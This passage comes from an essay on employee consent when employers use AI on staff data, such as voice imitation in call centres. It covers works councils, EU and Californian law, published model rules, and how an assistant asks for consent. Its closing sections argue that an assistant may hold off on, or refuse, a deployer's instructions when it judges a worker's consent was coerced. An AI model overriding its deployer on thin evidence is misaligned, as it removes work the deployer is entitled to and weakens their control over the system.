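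A call-centre agent could make the objection more personally. She is an adult with a mortgage, she likes the idea of the imitation, and she has negotiated harder things. Under these rules, she has to wait two weeks and hear about an adviser she did not ask for. If she works in a team of three, the company may decide not to ask her, because her colleagues could not refuse in private.

This objection doesn't apply to most of the safeguards, because they change how an institution asks without limiting what a person may answer. An employee who wants to accept can do so on the first day and ignore the adviser. Hiding her answer from her manager doesn't disadvantage her unless she hoped to be rewarded for accepting. The safeguards take a little of her time, but they give her colleagues a practical way to refuse.

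The objection is stronger against rules that restrict the offer itself. The limit on advantages for prisoners makes sense as protection, but it depends on prison living conditions and earnings. The worse a prison is, the smaller the benefit that might cloud a prisoner's judgement. Improving the conditions would be fairer than keeping the payment low. An employer that worries about unduly influencing badly paid agents could likewise offer them less for their voices or raise their wages.

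The small team is the hardest case because protecting one agent may mean excluding another. The company can often avoid this by giving the whole team any tools or payments that come with the project and choosing participants from the entire workforce. If it can't, excluding the team seems right when the imitation could cost people their jobs. Exclusion would be excessive for a photograph in the staff newsletter, since a colleague who declines has little to fear.

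### No ethics board

In research, a review board decides whether the investigators' safeguards are good enough. It reads the plan before anyone is recruited and can demand changes or reject the study. Under the Common Rule, the board must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one who has no other tie to the institution. Boards make mistakes, and some focus more on paperwork than on whether people feel pressured to take part. But a researcher who wants to recruit her own students still has to convince reviewers who do not need the data.

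Most AI deployments have no equivalent. The Belmont Report applies to research, which it defines as an activity designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and a company that copies its agents is trying to build a product. Even a private company that publishes research may fall outside the Common Rule if it uses no federal money. In 2012 Facebook changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds to see whether it affected what they posted. Cornell University's review board decided it did not need to review the work of the Cornell researchers involved because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes. The journal that published the study later expressed concern that people might not have been able to opt out, but noted that Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule.

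A deployer can appoint its own panel, with outside members and an elected employee. The panel will resemble a review board only if it sees a request for consent before staff do and can stop it. If an employer chooses the members and can overrule them when a launch date approaches, it is still judging its own request.

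## Settling the matter when individual consent cannot

In some workplaces, consent cannot be free however the request is designed, because the pressure comes from the relationship itself. Suppose a family's AI assistant asks their live-in carer, whose visa depends on the family, whether it may analyse video of her at work. She has no colleagues among whom a refusal could go unnoticed, and the family is her only employer. An independent adviser could explain her rights, but she would still have to live with the family after refusing.

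Some critics of workplace consent think most jobs are like hers to some degree. If they are right, whether the employer may go ahead has to be settled by something other than individual consent. The workforce could decide together, or the law could ban the practice even for workers who agree to it. A weaker alternative is to require the employer to inform and consult its staff before it decides.

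### Why the relationship might be the problem

A call centre can protect its agents better than the family can protect the carer, but its safeguards only block penalties that somebody has thought of. Over several years a manager decides who works at Christmas, whose lateness to overlook and what to write in a reference, and no policy covers every such decision. An agent therefore has reason to stay on good terms with her manager even if the company has promised that her answer will not affect how it treats her.

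The sociologist Michael Burawoy described a subtler influence that hardly depends on fear. In the 1970s he worked as a machine operator in a Chicago-area engine plant and asked why his colleagues worked so hard when managers rarely forced them to. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, summarise his answer, a game the workers called "making out". Workers earned a bonus for beating the quota on each job. Beating it took skill, passed the time and won respect from colleagues, so they enjoyed it for its own sake. By playing, they also accepted the rules, and while absorbed in the game they did not ask who set the quota or who kept the profit.

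Burawoy used "consent" to mean willing cooperation rather than permission, but his account applies to permission too. Suppose a call centre ranks its agents on a leaderboard and gives a gold badge to those whose imitations handle the most calls. An agent who is proud of her ranking presses Accept to keep it. She isn't afraid and would give the same answer in an anonymous survey, but her employer has shaped what she wants. Qin and Cheon see something similar on gig platforms, where badges and rankings draw people into overwork that looks voluntary.

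Qin and Cheon report that Burawoy's critics questioned his view of workers' psychological needs and his neglect of gender. His account is also difficult to use as a theory of permission, because people learn what to want from their parents, schools and friends too, and nobody thinks this invalidates everything they agree to. The badge is more suspect because the employer designed it and profits from the worker's answer, but this is only a reason to doubt what her yes shows, not proof that it is invalid.

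Workers can also harm one another by consenting freely. Suppose a company needs recordings from 50 of its 200 agents to build a system that would take over much of their work. It offers £500 to each agent who accepts, but the system would cost every agent £3,000 in lost hours, including those who refused. One agent's acceptance is unlikely to decide whether the company gets the 50 recordings it needs, so she gains £500 by accepting and loses almost nothing. If all 200 accept for this reason, each ends up £2,500 worse off.

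Nobody threatened these agents, and each agent's consent may be valid. But they were never offered the choice they would have preferred, which was to refuse together or hold out for more than £3,000 each. This seems a better argument for collective decisions than Burawoy's, because it does not require doubting what any agent says she wants.

### The objection that workers lose a choice

Suppose one of the 200 agents is leaving next year to train as a nurse, and the company offers her £5,000 for an imitation of her. She will have left before it reduces her hours. A rule that no employee can consent would deny her the money on the ground that her job keeps her from choosing freely, even though she is about to leave it.

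Liberals, who give great weight to people's right to make their own choices, can add that the structural argument would void ordinary agreements, such as one to work overtime, as would the view that need invalidates consent. And if a critic attributes a worker's enthusiasm to the game her employer set up, the worker could say nothing to show that she means it.

Critics of workplace consent can reply with the narrower claim that the employer cannot tell the future nurse from a frightened colleague who gives the same answer, so it should not let either answer settle the matter. This claim doesn't insult the nurse, but acting on it still costs her £5,000. It is convincing where the employer badly wants a yes and cannot hide who refused. Collective decisions also make sense where each yes leaves colleagues worse off. Neither condition applies to the film crew in the office, so the staff there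 should answer for themselves.

### Collective decisions

German workers have one of the strongest collective powers over monitoring. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so a system that analyses a worker's recorded calls would almost certainly count.

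If the employer and the council can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision replaces the agreement. The council's veto therefore stops the employer from acting alone, but the council cannot indefinitely block a system that the board finds reasonable. Since 2021 the law has presumed that a council needs an outside expert when it assesses AI, and the employer pays for the expert.

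A council can also win terms that an individual choosing between Accept and Decline could not. It might allow the company to learn from pooled calls but not to imitate anyone, and require it to delete the recordings after six months. Abraha (2024), in *Bargaining over Workers' Data Rights*, advises unions and works councils to go further and press employers to stop relying on consent for most uses of staff data, and to secure the right to audit algorithms. Where an employer does use consent, Abraha advises them to make sure that workers can withdraw it without suffering for it.

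In France, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its elected social and economic committee before it introduces new technology or ways of monitoring staff. The committee can hire an expert and give a negative opinion, but the company may still go ahead once the consultation is finished. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended AI tools that a company had started to pilot while it was still consulting its committee.

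Unions can negotiate similar limits where they have enough members to make an employer bargain. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, gives examples from American media. The Writers Guild's 2023 agreement bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from using AI-generated text to reduce writers' credit or pay. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, negotiated rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. An actor still decides whether a studio may replicate her, but the union has already settled some of the terms. This reduces the pressure on her, though she may still fear losing the part if she refuses.

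### What a works agreement cannot permit

Employees might worry that a council will give up rights they would have kept. *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23), a 2024 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, limits this risk. An employee sued after a German company sent employees' data to its parent company to test Workday, a personnel management program. A works agreement had authorised the transfer of some of the data.

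German labour courts had largely given employers and works councils some leeway in their agreements, according to *European Court of Justice*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. The European Court of Justice rejected that leeway, so these agreements must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including a lawful basis for using the data. LexBlog notes that courts can review them in full. A call centre that has no lawful basis for imitating an agent therefore cannot get one by persuading the works council to sign.

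The employee eventually won €200 in the Federal Labour Court, according to a digest by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Fiedler explains in *Germany* that the company had transferred more data than the agreement allowed. The court could therefore rule for him without deciding whether the agreement was valid. €200 will not deter a large company, although 400 agents with the same claim could cost it €80,000.

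### Bans that no consent lifts

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It makes no exception for consent, so an employer would break the rule even if every employee had signed a form. A school likewise cannot use AI to infer from a pupil's facial expressions whether she is bored, even if her parents agree.

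The European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the ban only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. In an EU call centre, a score based on how angry an agent sounds would be illegal, but one based on a transcript of the same call probably would not. The call centre may also use software to detect anger in its customers. Physical states such as tiredness do not count as emotions, so a haulage company may use AI to detect that a driver is falling asleep.

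California has passed a similar ban that is not limited to biometric data. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system. An employee's consent does not lift the ban, which seems to cover the transcript as well as the voice. Some aerospace and defence work is exempt. Employers may still use surveillance tools to ensure safety, but it is unclear whether such a tool may infer emotions.

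A California State Assembly committee analyzed an earlier draft and called the practices the draft covered "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". The doubts about the science are a good reason to ignore consent. If software cannot reliably tell whether an agent is angry, her agreement does not make the score more accurate or its effect on her pay fairer.

The final law is much weaker than the first drafts. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) records that legislators dropped limits on facial recognition and on drawing conclusions from the way people walk. They also removed a provision letting employees sue, which leaves enforcement mainly to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The penalty is at most $500 per violation.

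A ban can also reintroduce consent through an exception. GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) contains another new Californian law, which forbids surveillance of employees in workplace bathrooms. An employer does not break it if an employee "voluntarily chooses" to bring a surveillance tool into one. The law doesn't define a voluntary choice, and an employee whose manager has complained about her breaks might keep her headset on even though employees generally have the right to leave such tools outside.

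The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, has a longer list of bans. Abraha explains that these platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or collect data about them outside working time. The directive also forbids using personal data to predict whether someone will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

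The rule on private conversations would help the agent who rang a school about her sick child, but the directive protects only platform workers and she works for a call centre. Abraha wants unions to push for the same protections in all jobs. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management (the use of software to do part of a manager's job) that would extend similar bans to other workplaces. The Commission does not have to act on the request, and the Parliament and the member states would still have to approve any proposal.

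### Duties to inform and consult

The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that closed on 30 September, asks whether Britain needs new rules on workplace monitoring. It defines monitoring technology as digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers, or to make decisions based on it. The definition seems broad enough to include a system that learns from an agent's calls how to imitate her.

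One option is a statutory code of practice. An employee could not sue an employer just for ignoring the code. But if she won another claim, such as unfair dismissal, the tribunal could increase her compensation by up to 25% if the employer had unreasonably failed to follow the code. An award of £10,000 could rise to £12,500. An employee who kept her job and only objected to the recording would get no compensation.

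A stronger option is a legal duty to consult and negotiate with a union or, if there is none, with elected representatives. The employer would have to seek agreement but could go ahead without it. If it skipped the process, a tribunal could order it to compensate staff but probably not to remove the technology. According to the consultation, monitoring often grows through pilots and software updates, so it may be hard to say when the duty applies. The remaining option is guidance with no legal force. The government said it had no settled preference and might not intervene at all.

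California's new laws mostly require employers to explain their decisions afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed four of them on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) gives the signed text of one law, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 and bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must check its output against other evidence, such as work samples or a manager's evaluation. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it used the system and, if asked, describe the data about the employee. An earlier draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have given the employee a copy of the last 12 months of data.

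SB 947 would give some protection to an agent who refuses to be imitated and then loses her job because of a low score. The company could not dismiss her on the score alone, and the description of her data might help her find out why her score fell. But the law covers discipline and dismissal, so it may not cover a cut in her variable pay. It also forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under it, but refusing to share one's voice is not one of those rights.

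Another of the four laws, SB 951, adds information about AI to the notices that employers must already give before large layoffs. Xinhua reports that this requirement applies when automation wholly or substantially causes the job losses. An agent would learn from such a notice that software was replacing her, long after she had agreed to help build it. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes a report in which Californian research and labour groups ask for more, including a right to know when and how employers use monitoring software.

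Employers object to the cost of notices. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both Senate bills partly for this reason, and Newsom vetoed a predecessor of SB 947 in 2025. HR Dive quotes his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using harmless tools. His complaint was reasonable, because staff who receive notices about every scheduling program will soon stop reading them. Spain's Riders Law avoids some of this problem because, as Marciniak explains, it requires that workers' representatives receive the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions.

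### Who loses under each substitute

A collective agreement binds people who voted against it. Suppose a company has 170 office staff and 30 phone agents, and offers everyone a pay rise if the works council lets the company imitate the agents. The office staff could outvote the agents and lose nothing. In the EU, the agents could challenge the agreement in court because of the ruling on works agreements. California gives unions more freedom to bargain away legal protections. A union can waive all of SB 947 if the agreement says so clearly, sets wages and working conditions, and includes some protection from algorithmic management.

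Many workplaces have no union or works council. The Meta employees who signed the petition, for example, had no works council whose agreement the company needed. Workers without representatives depend more on how a regulator or court weighs the employer's interests, and they may lose. Abraha describes a 2023 ruling in which a German administrative court allowed an employer to monitor individual workers constantly. The regional data protection authority had considered this unlawful, and it appealed.

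An employer without a works council could let staff elect representatives, or promise to respect the result of a secret ballot run by an outside body. Neither would help the live-in carer, who has no colleagues to vote with. A ban suits her better because she doesn't have to refuse, but it would be hard to enforce inside a private home, where she may be the only person who could report a breach.

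Bans also block uses of AI that workers want. Amellio, the fictional wellbeing app from the focus groups, might warn an exhausted agent that she is close to burnout. If it read emotions in her voice to do this, her employer could not offer it in the EU, because the Commission's guidelines do not treat general monitoring for stress or burnout as a medical or safety use. She can still use a similar app of her own outside work, so she loses some convenience and perhaps has to pay for the app. That seems a reasonable sacrifice to protect colleagues whose managers would use the same readings against them. A ban on every use of voice recordings would be much harder to defend, because it would also stop an assistant from writing her notes.

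### When to add an individual opt-out

Collective consent can set the rules for everyone and still let individuals refuse. Whether it should allow refusal depends mainly on what the employer would take from each person, and on whether leaving someone out would defeat the purpose or burden her colleagues. The table applies this to the call centre.

| Use of the recordings | What the collective decision can do | What each agent can do |
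|---|---|---|
| Checking a sample of calls for quality | Limit the sample and forbid other uses | Challenge a score, but not leave the sample |
| Learning from pooled calls how refunds work | Allow it, and require the company to remove private calls | Keep her calls out without giving a reason |
| Imitating one agent | Forbid it, or set the pay and the limits on use | Refuse, and no imitation goes ahead without her yes |
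| Inferring agents' emotions from their voices | Nothing in the EU or California, where the law bans it | Nothing, because her consent does not lift the ban |

A collective decision should be enough for quality checks, because they would fail if the rudest agents could leave the sample. Agents can be allowed to opt out of the pooled calls with little loss to the company. If ten of 200 leave, it still has about 95% of the recordings. Imitating an agent's voice requires more than an opt-out, because a majority of her colleagues has no more authority over her voice than her manager has. They can agree on what the company must pay to use it, but they can't consent for her.

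The company can reasonably offer individuals a choice even though their choices are unreliable, because it would not be relying on their consent for the pooled analysis, and agents too frightened to opt out would still have the limits that their representatives negotiated.

Individuals should usually be able to add protection but not remove it. If the agents vote against imitation to protect their jobs, the assistant should not then ask them one by one for consent, because that would recreate the situation in which each gains £500 and all lose £3,000. The future nurse loses her £5,000 under this rule, but her colleagues could make an exception for her if one imitation would not threaten their work.

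Someone also has to keep the list of people who opt out. A works council is an obvious choice, but Abraha warns that data protection law appears to treat the council as part of the employer, even though the council may hold information that managers should not see. The agreement should therefore bar managers from opening the list and require the company to pay for storing it securely.

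## What the assistant should say, and what it should do with the answer

Even if a works council lets the company imitate its call-centre agents, the company still has to ask each agent for permission. Suppose it uses an AI assistant to ask them. The company writes the assistant's instructions, but the underlying model usually comes from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Both publish rules for how their models should behave, some of which the company cannot switch off.

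### What a deployer cannot change

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), written mostly by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It calls the deployer the "operator" and the employee in the conversation the "user". Claude should treat an operator's instructions much as a new employee treats a manager's, and follow them if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. For example, an airline can tell Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its answer as advice about delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets.

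If the operator and the user want different things, Claude should lean towards the operator. But an operator may only restrict or adjust the help Claude gives, and may not turn Claude against the people it is talking to. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default:

- tell users what it cannot help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere
- not deceive them in ways that could cause real harm or that they would object to
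- not manipulate them against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or making threats
- not help with clearly illegal actions against them, such as unauthorised data collection
- not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks
- preserve their basic dignity, and give safety information if a life is at risk.

A user can waive some of these protections, but an operator cannot.

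An employer therefore could not have Claude tell agents that an offer ends at noon if it doesn't. An instruction not to discuss job losses is harder to judge. Claude should at least tell an agent who asks that it can't discuss them, so that she can ask her union. But Anthropic also rules out withholding information in ways that damage users' interests, which seems to require Claude to say more. An airline passenger can look up the weather, but an agent who doesn't know that the imitation might take her calls doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. Claude should either tell her or not ask for her consent.

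OpenAI published a new version of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI updated the rules because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI sets the boundaries, "developers" (called deployers in this discussion) direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). One of the Model Spec's five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

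Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Root-level rules, which appear only in the Spec, rank highest, and neither deployers nor users can override them. OpenAI's description of these rules now puts more emphasis on preventing exposure of private information and breaches of the law. However, OpenAI moved the duty to control and communicate side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly override it, and deployers, who rank above users, presumably can too. If an assistant kept a copy of an agent's voice while writing her notes, that copy would be such a side effect.

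Neither document appears to have a rule for consent that a user gives under pressure from the deployer. The closest example, from Askell and Carlsmith, is a user who must fix some code or "their boss will fire them". Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. That user wants the code fixed, so Claude helps by doing what the boss demands, but an agent who accepts an imitation to keep her job may want the assistant to do nothing.

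The published rules are an imperfect guide to what a particular assistant will do. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Deployers must separately accept a usage policy, and *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic tightened its rules on surveillance from 12 November. A company should check the current policy before it builds anything.

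### What the request should contain

An agent needs five facts before she answers.

1. Who wants the action. "I'd like to learn from your calls" makes the request sound like the assistant's own idea. The message should name the company, and the developer too if it will receive the recordings.
2. What the action covers, including which recordings, over what period, and what the result might be used for.
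3. Who will see the answer, including anyone who can open the assistant's logs.
4. What follows if she refuses.
5. What she can have instead, such as call notes without the imitation.

The fourth is the easiest to get wrong, because the assistant should promise only what it has grounds for. It can know some consequences directly, such as that it will keep writing notes for people who decline. It can report a commitment as someone else's, as in "The company has agreed in writing not to use your answer in decisions about pay." It doesn't know what her manager will do, so it has no basis for saying "Declining won't affect you in any way." If it has read a message in which the manager threatens to take people who refuse off the day shift, that sentence would be a lie about what she most needs to know. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should not say it even if the company insists.

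Some employees will worry more if the assistant says "I can't check what individual managers do" than if it makes a flat promise. But they probably already suspect that it can't check, and a promise that turns out to be false will make them doubt everything else in the message.

A poor version of the call-centre request might look like this:

> Great news! You've been chosen to help shape the future of customer care. I'd like to learn from your amazing calls so that we can keep improving our service. Most of your team has already joined, and saying no won't affect you in any way. Places close at 5 p.m. today.
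>
> Accept / Remind me tomorrow

It doesn't mention an imitation, so accepting would not permit one. It tells her what her colleagues did, sets a deadline that probably has no purpose, and makes a promise nobody has checked. It also gives her no way to refuse. A better version would be longer and less cheerful:

> The company wants to build an AI system that imitates how you handle customers. It would learn from your calls and chats over the past year, and it would copy your voice. It could take calls that you would otherwise take, and the company may then need fewer agents.
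>
> A university is collecting the answers. Your manager and the company's administrators cannot see yours. The company will also leave out some people who say yes, so having no imitation won't show that you refused.
>
> If you say no, I will keep writing your call notes and your targets will stay the same. The company has agreed in writing not to use your answer in decisions about pay, shifts or jobs. I can't check what individual managers do. An independent adviser can answer questions now, or help if you think someone has penalised you.
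>
> If you say yes, you will get £40 for each month that the company uses the imitation. You can stop at any time, and the company will delete it within seven days.
>
> You have two weeks. If you don't answer, that counts as a no.
>
> Yes / No

Every sentence in this message commits someone to something, so the company may have to change its practices before sending it. If managers can open the answers, the message has to warn her, and the company may prefer to block managers' access once it sees that warning in a draft. This message will probably get fewer yeses than the first version, since some people would have said yes to that one without knowing what they were accepting.

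### When to ask, and how often

The assistant should ask for each permission separately, for example one to use a person's wording and another to use their voice. The Yes and No buttons should be the same size and equally easy to reach, and each should take one click. Midas Nouwens and colleagues tested cookie banners in a field experiment with 40 people in 2020. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. An employer that hides the refusal behind "More options" can therefore expect more people to agree, but each yes will be weaker evidence that the person wanted to.

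Once an agent has said no, the assistant should not raise the matter again. Suppose she doesn't want an imitation but has a 10% chance of pressing Yes each time she is asked, because she is tired or no longer expects her answer to count. If the assistant asks monthly for a year and that chance stays the same, there is a 72% chance she will accept at least once. The company could then point to a recorded yes, although she refused almost every time. A "Remind me tomorrow" option has the same effect and also hides her refusal from the company.

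The company may ask once more if it changes the project substantially, for example by dropping the copy of her voice. A new manager or a missed sign-up target doesn't count. The new message should explain what has changed. She should be able to change her answer in the settings at any time. Consent to something ongoing should expire after perhaps a year, since she may have forgotten giving it, and the company should stop if she doesn't renew it.

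### Prompts that people approve without reading

AI agents that work on a user's computer often ask for permission, and users nearly always give it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission prompts. It saw a risk that they would stop paying attention, so it introduced a mode in which another AI system screens many of the actions instead. In February it had reported that new users let the program run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that many were watching the work as a whole.

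The 93% is an approval rate, so it doesn't show how many people read the prompts. Most actions a programming agent proposes are harmless, and a careful reader might approve nearly all of them too. There seems to be no good published figure for how many prompts people approve unread. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues did measure attention in a 2012 study of Android users, and found that only 17% of participants looked at the permissions an app requested while they were installing it.

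A prompt asking an agent to approve an imitation of her voice should look different from routine prompts, and the key she presses to dismiss those should not work on it. If an assistant shows her 50 prompts a day and 49 are about opening a customer's file, she will probably answer the one about her voice the same way. A programmer can usually reverse a bad edit after approving it, but the agent may not find out what she approved until months later, when a customer mentions having spoken to her.

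The assistant should also show fewer routine prompts. Askell and Carlsmith consider it a fault for Claude to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes another approach, in which users define what an always-on agent, called a dot, may do on its own, and a separate check runs before it acts. An employee could use a standing rule like "never share recordings of my voice" to refuse once for every project. A standing permission is riskier at work, because the employer may have set it for her.

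Response time is a rough check on whether she read the request. The better version above is about 200 words, which takes most people almost a minute to read. If she presses Yes after four seconds, the assistant should ask her to look at it again, unless she has already seen it on paper. It should not do this after a quick no, since she can decline a project without understanding it.

### Acting on each answer

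The standard of consent the assistant should require depends on how intrusive the action is and how easily the company could undo it. The table compares imitating the agent with showing new staff one of her chats with her name left on it, which the company could stop doing tomorrow.

| Her answer | Showing one of her chats | Imitating her |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with no sign of pressure | Go ahead | Go ahead if the deployer has made refusal safe, after a week in which she can change her mind |
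| Yes, with signs of pressure | Remove her name, or ask her privately | Hold off, and ask her privately if she can answer safely |
| No | Don't use the chat or ask again | Don't build it or ask again |
| Silence | Treat it as a no | Treat it as a no |
| Withdrawal | Take the chat down | Stop using the imitation at once, delete it, and tell her what the company can't get back |

**A yes with no sign of pressure** is weaker evidence of willingness than it looks, because frightened people often accept without comment. Suppose that 100 of 200 employees are willing and all of them accept, as do 80 of the 100 who are unwilling. Suppose too that two of the willing and 16 of the unwilling who accept say something that suggests pressure. Only two of those 18 people (11%) are willing, so a sign of pressure is strong evidence of unwillingness. But of the 162 who accept without showing a sign, 98 (60%)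 are willing, hardly more than the 56% among everyone who accepts. For an imitation, the assistant should therefore rely on a yes with no sign of pressure only if the deployer has made refusing safe.

When she says yes, the clearest signs of pressure are remarks about whether she has a choice, such as "I suppose I have to", or a question about whether her manager will find out. Another is that she changes her answer from no to yes just after meeting with her manager. A short or grumpy answer is a weak sign, since people are often curt with software.

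An employee who says "I suppose I have to" may be mistaken. If she can refuse, the assistant should tell her so and ask which she prefers: "You don't have to. Shall I leave you out?" It shouldn't ask why, because her reasons may be private, as they were for the autistic participant in Chowdhary's study. If she still says yes and the matter is minor, the assistant should accept her answer. If she has no choice, the company should have sent a notice instead of asking for her consent.

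She also needs somewhere safe to answer. If the employer can read the conversation, asking "Do you feel under pressure?" creates a record that could get her into trouble. In that case, the assistant should hold off on the action without questioning her, and give the outside adviser's contact details to everyone who accepts, so that nobody can tell whom it was worried about.

Doing a narrower version of the project can be a sensible compromise, but if she agreed to the whole project out of fear, her consent isn't valid for half of it either. The narrower version should be something the company could do without her consent, such as writing her call notes, or something so minor that a mistake would do her very little harm.

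If the person says no, the assistant should accept that without asking for a reason or offering a smaller favour in its place. Anthropic's rules support treating a no differently from a yes, because Claude should be more cautious about an instruction that unlocks something than about one that makes it more careful. It therefore needs less proof that an instruction to be more careful is genuine. A manager's email saying "My whole team agrees" is only information about what the manager thinks, and doesn't count as anyone's consent.

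If she doesn't reply, it is reasonable for the assistant to send one reminder, because she may have missed the message. The reminder should repeat that doing nothing means no. After the deadline, the assistant should record silence and refusal in the same way, so that a manager who sees the list can't tell who refused and who didn't answer.

**Withdrawal.** If she mentions during another task that she wishes she had never agreed, the assistant should ask once whether she wants to stop, and pause the imitation until she answers. The company loses a few calls during the pause. If she withdraws, the assistant shouldn't make her click through screens about how much customers like the imitation.

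### Telling the deployer without exposing the person

If the assistant concludes that some of the consent it collected is unreliable, the company needs to know, or it will act on that consent. But if the assistant reports that one person in a team of three sounded reluctant, the manager will probably guess who it was, and that employee may be punished for a refusal she never made.

The safest time to object is before anyone has answered. If the family with the live-in carer tells its assistant to ask her for permission to analyse video of her, the assistant can tell the family that it could not treat her yes as consent. This reveals nothing about her, since nobody has asked her yet.

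After people have answered, the assistant can still report problems that don't depend on what any one person said. For example, it can warn the company that a team's answers are doubtful based only on a manager's message that "everyone is encouraged to accept". It should report reluctance only as totals across a large group, without quotations, and send the report to someone outside the line of management. It should also send the report on a fixed date, because one that arrives an hour after an employee's conversation identifies her, however carefully it is worded.

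The assistant may also remember too much. Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec has several pages on using memories and other context, including an instruction not to reveal private information. An assistant that serves both an agent and her manager should not be able to recall her answer, or any hesitation over it, when working for him.

The assistant can do all of this without lying to the company. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should basically never deceive anyone, though it may decline to reveal something. If a manager asks whether a particular agent refused, the assistant can answer that it doesn't disclose individual replies. It should give the same answer about agents who accepted, because otherwise the manager will be able to tell who refused.

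### What the assistant cannot see

An assistant has only a few lines of text, which don't include the fact that the agent's rent is due or what her manager said in the corridor. "I suppose I have to" might express fear, or it might just be how she talks. Asking software to judge whether she felt free may therefore seem absurd.

The deployment already shows the assistant that there is an imbalance of power, because an employer is asking its own staff for something that belongs to them. The assistant can't see how much this matters to a particular employee, so the rule for serious actions depends on what the company has done to make refusal safe, which someone can check.

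Giving the assistant access to more information would be a mistake. To find out what the manager said, it would have to read the team's messages, so trying to protect the agent's consent would create another form of surveillance. Listening for reluctance in her voice would probably break the European ban on inferring emotions from biometric data at work, and Californian law might rule out inferring reluctance from her typed replies. The assistant should therefore respond to what she says about her choice and, if that is unclear, ask her. It should not try to work out how she feels, even though this means it will miss many frightened people.

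### Whether it is paternalistic to question a yes

An adult who has said yes may resent software that asks whether she means it. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview" and not to be condescending about users' ability to decide for themselves. The Model Spec, in a similar passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help a person reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide as her actual decision.

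That passage permits asking an agent one question if she says "I suppose I have to". It rules out treating the remark as a hidden no and recording a refusal she never gave. It also weighs against a company recording a yes for her because it predicts she would be glad to take part.

The rule is harder to defend when the assistant holds off on an imitation even though she has confirmed that she wants it. Suppose she needs the £40 a month and has said yes twice, but her manager has threatened the team and the company has done nothing about it. The assistant is declining to act for a company that has threatened her and so can't rely on her answer. This isn't paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good, because the assistant isn't judging that the imitation would be bad for her. That distinction is sound, but she still goes without money she needs. She has a fair complaint,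 and it should be against the company, which could withdraw the threat and ask again the same week.

The assistant should question a yes only when the answer shows signs of pressure or the action is one of the few that are hard to undo. Questioning every yes would be patronising, and it would be useless because people would soon click through the second question as they did the first.

### Whether a deployer is entitled to obedience

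A company that pays for an assistant can expect it to follow lawful instructions without debating each one, and Anthropic's rules largely support this. If the assistant refused to help whenever a philosopher would call someone's consent coerced, employers could not rely on it, and they might switch to software that never objects.

The assistant can avoid much of this conflict by describing the situation accurately. It can tell an employee in Illinois that the company requires a voiceprint release and may dismiss her for refusing, and it can record her signature as a release. It should not call this a free choice or record her signature as evidence that she was willing. The company's right to impose the condition doesn't entitle it to have the assistant misdescribe that condition.

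In the remaining case, a company tells the assistant to go ahead with an imitation even though the assistant has good evidence that the agent agreed out of fear. Anthropic's rules let Claude refuse an instruction that would actively harm a user, but it is debatable whether a lawful imitation counts. The decision should depend on the strength of the evidence and the size of the harm. Refusing seems right if the assistant has seen a manager's written threat and the imitation would clone the agent's voice, but not if the only evidence is one ambiguous remark and the imitation is a chat to show to trainees.

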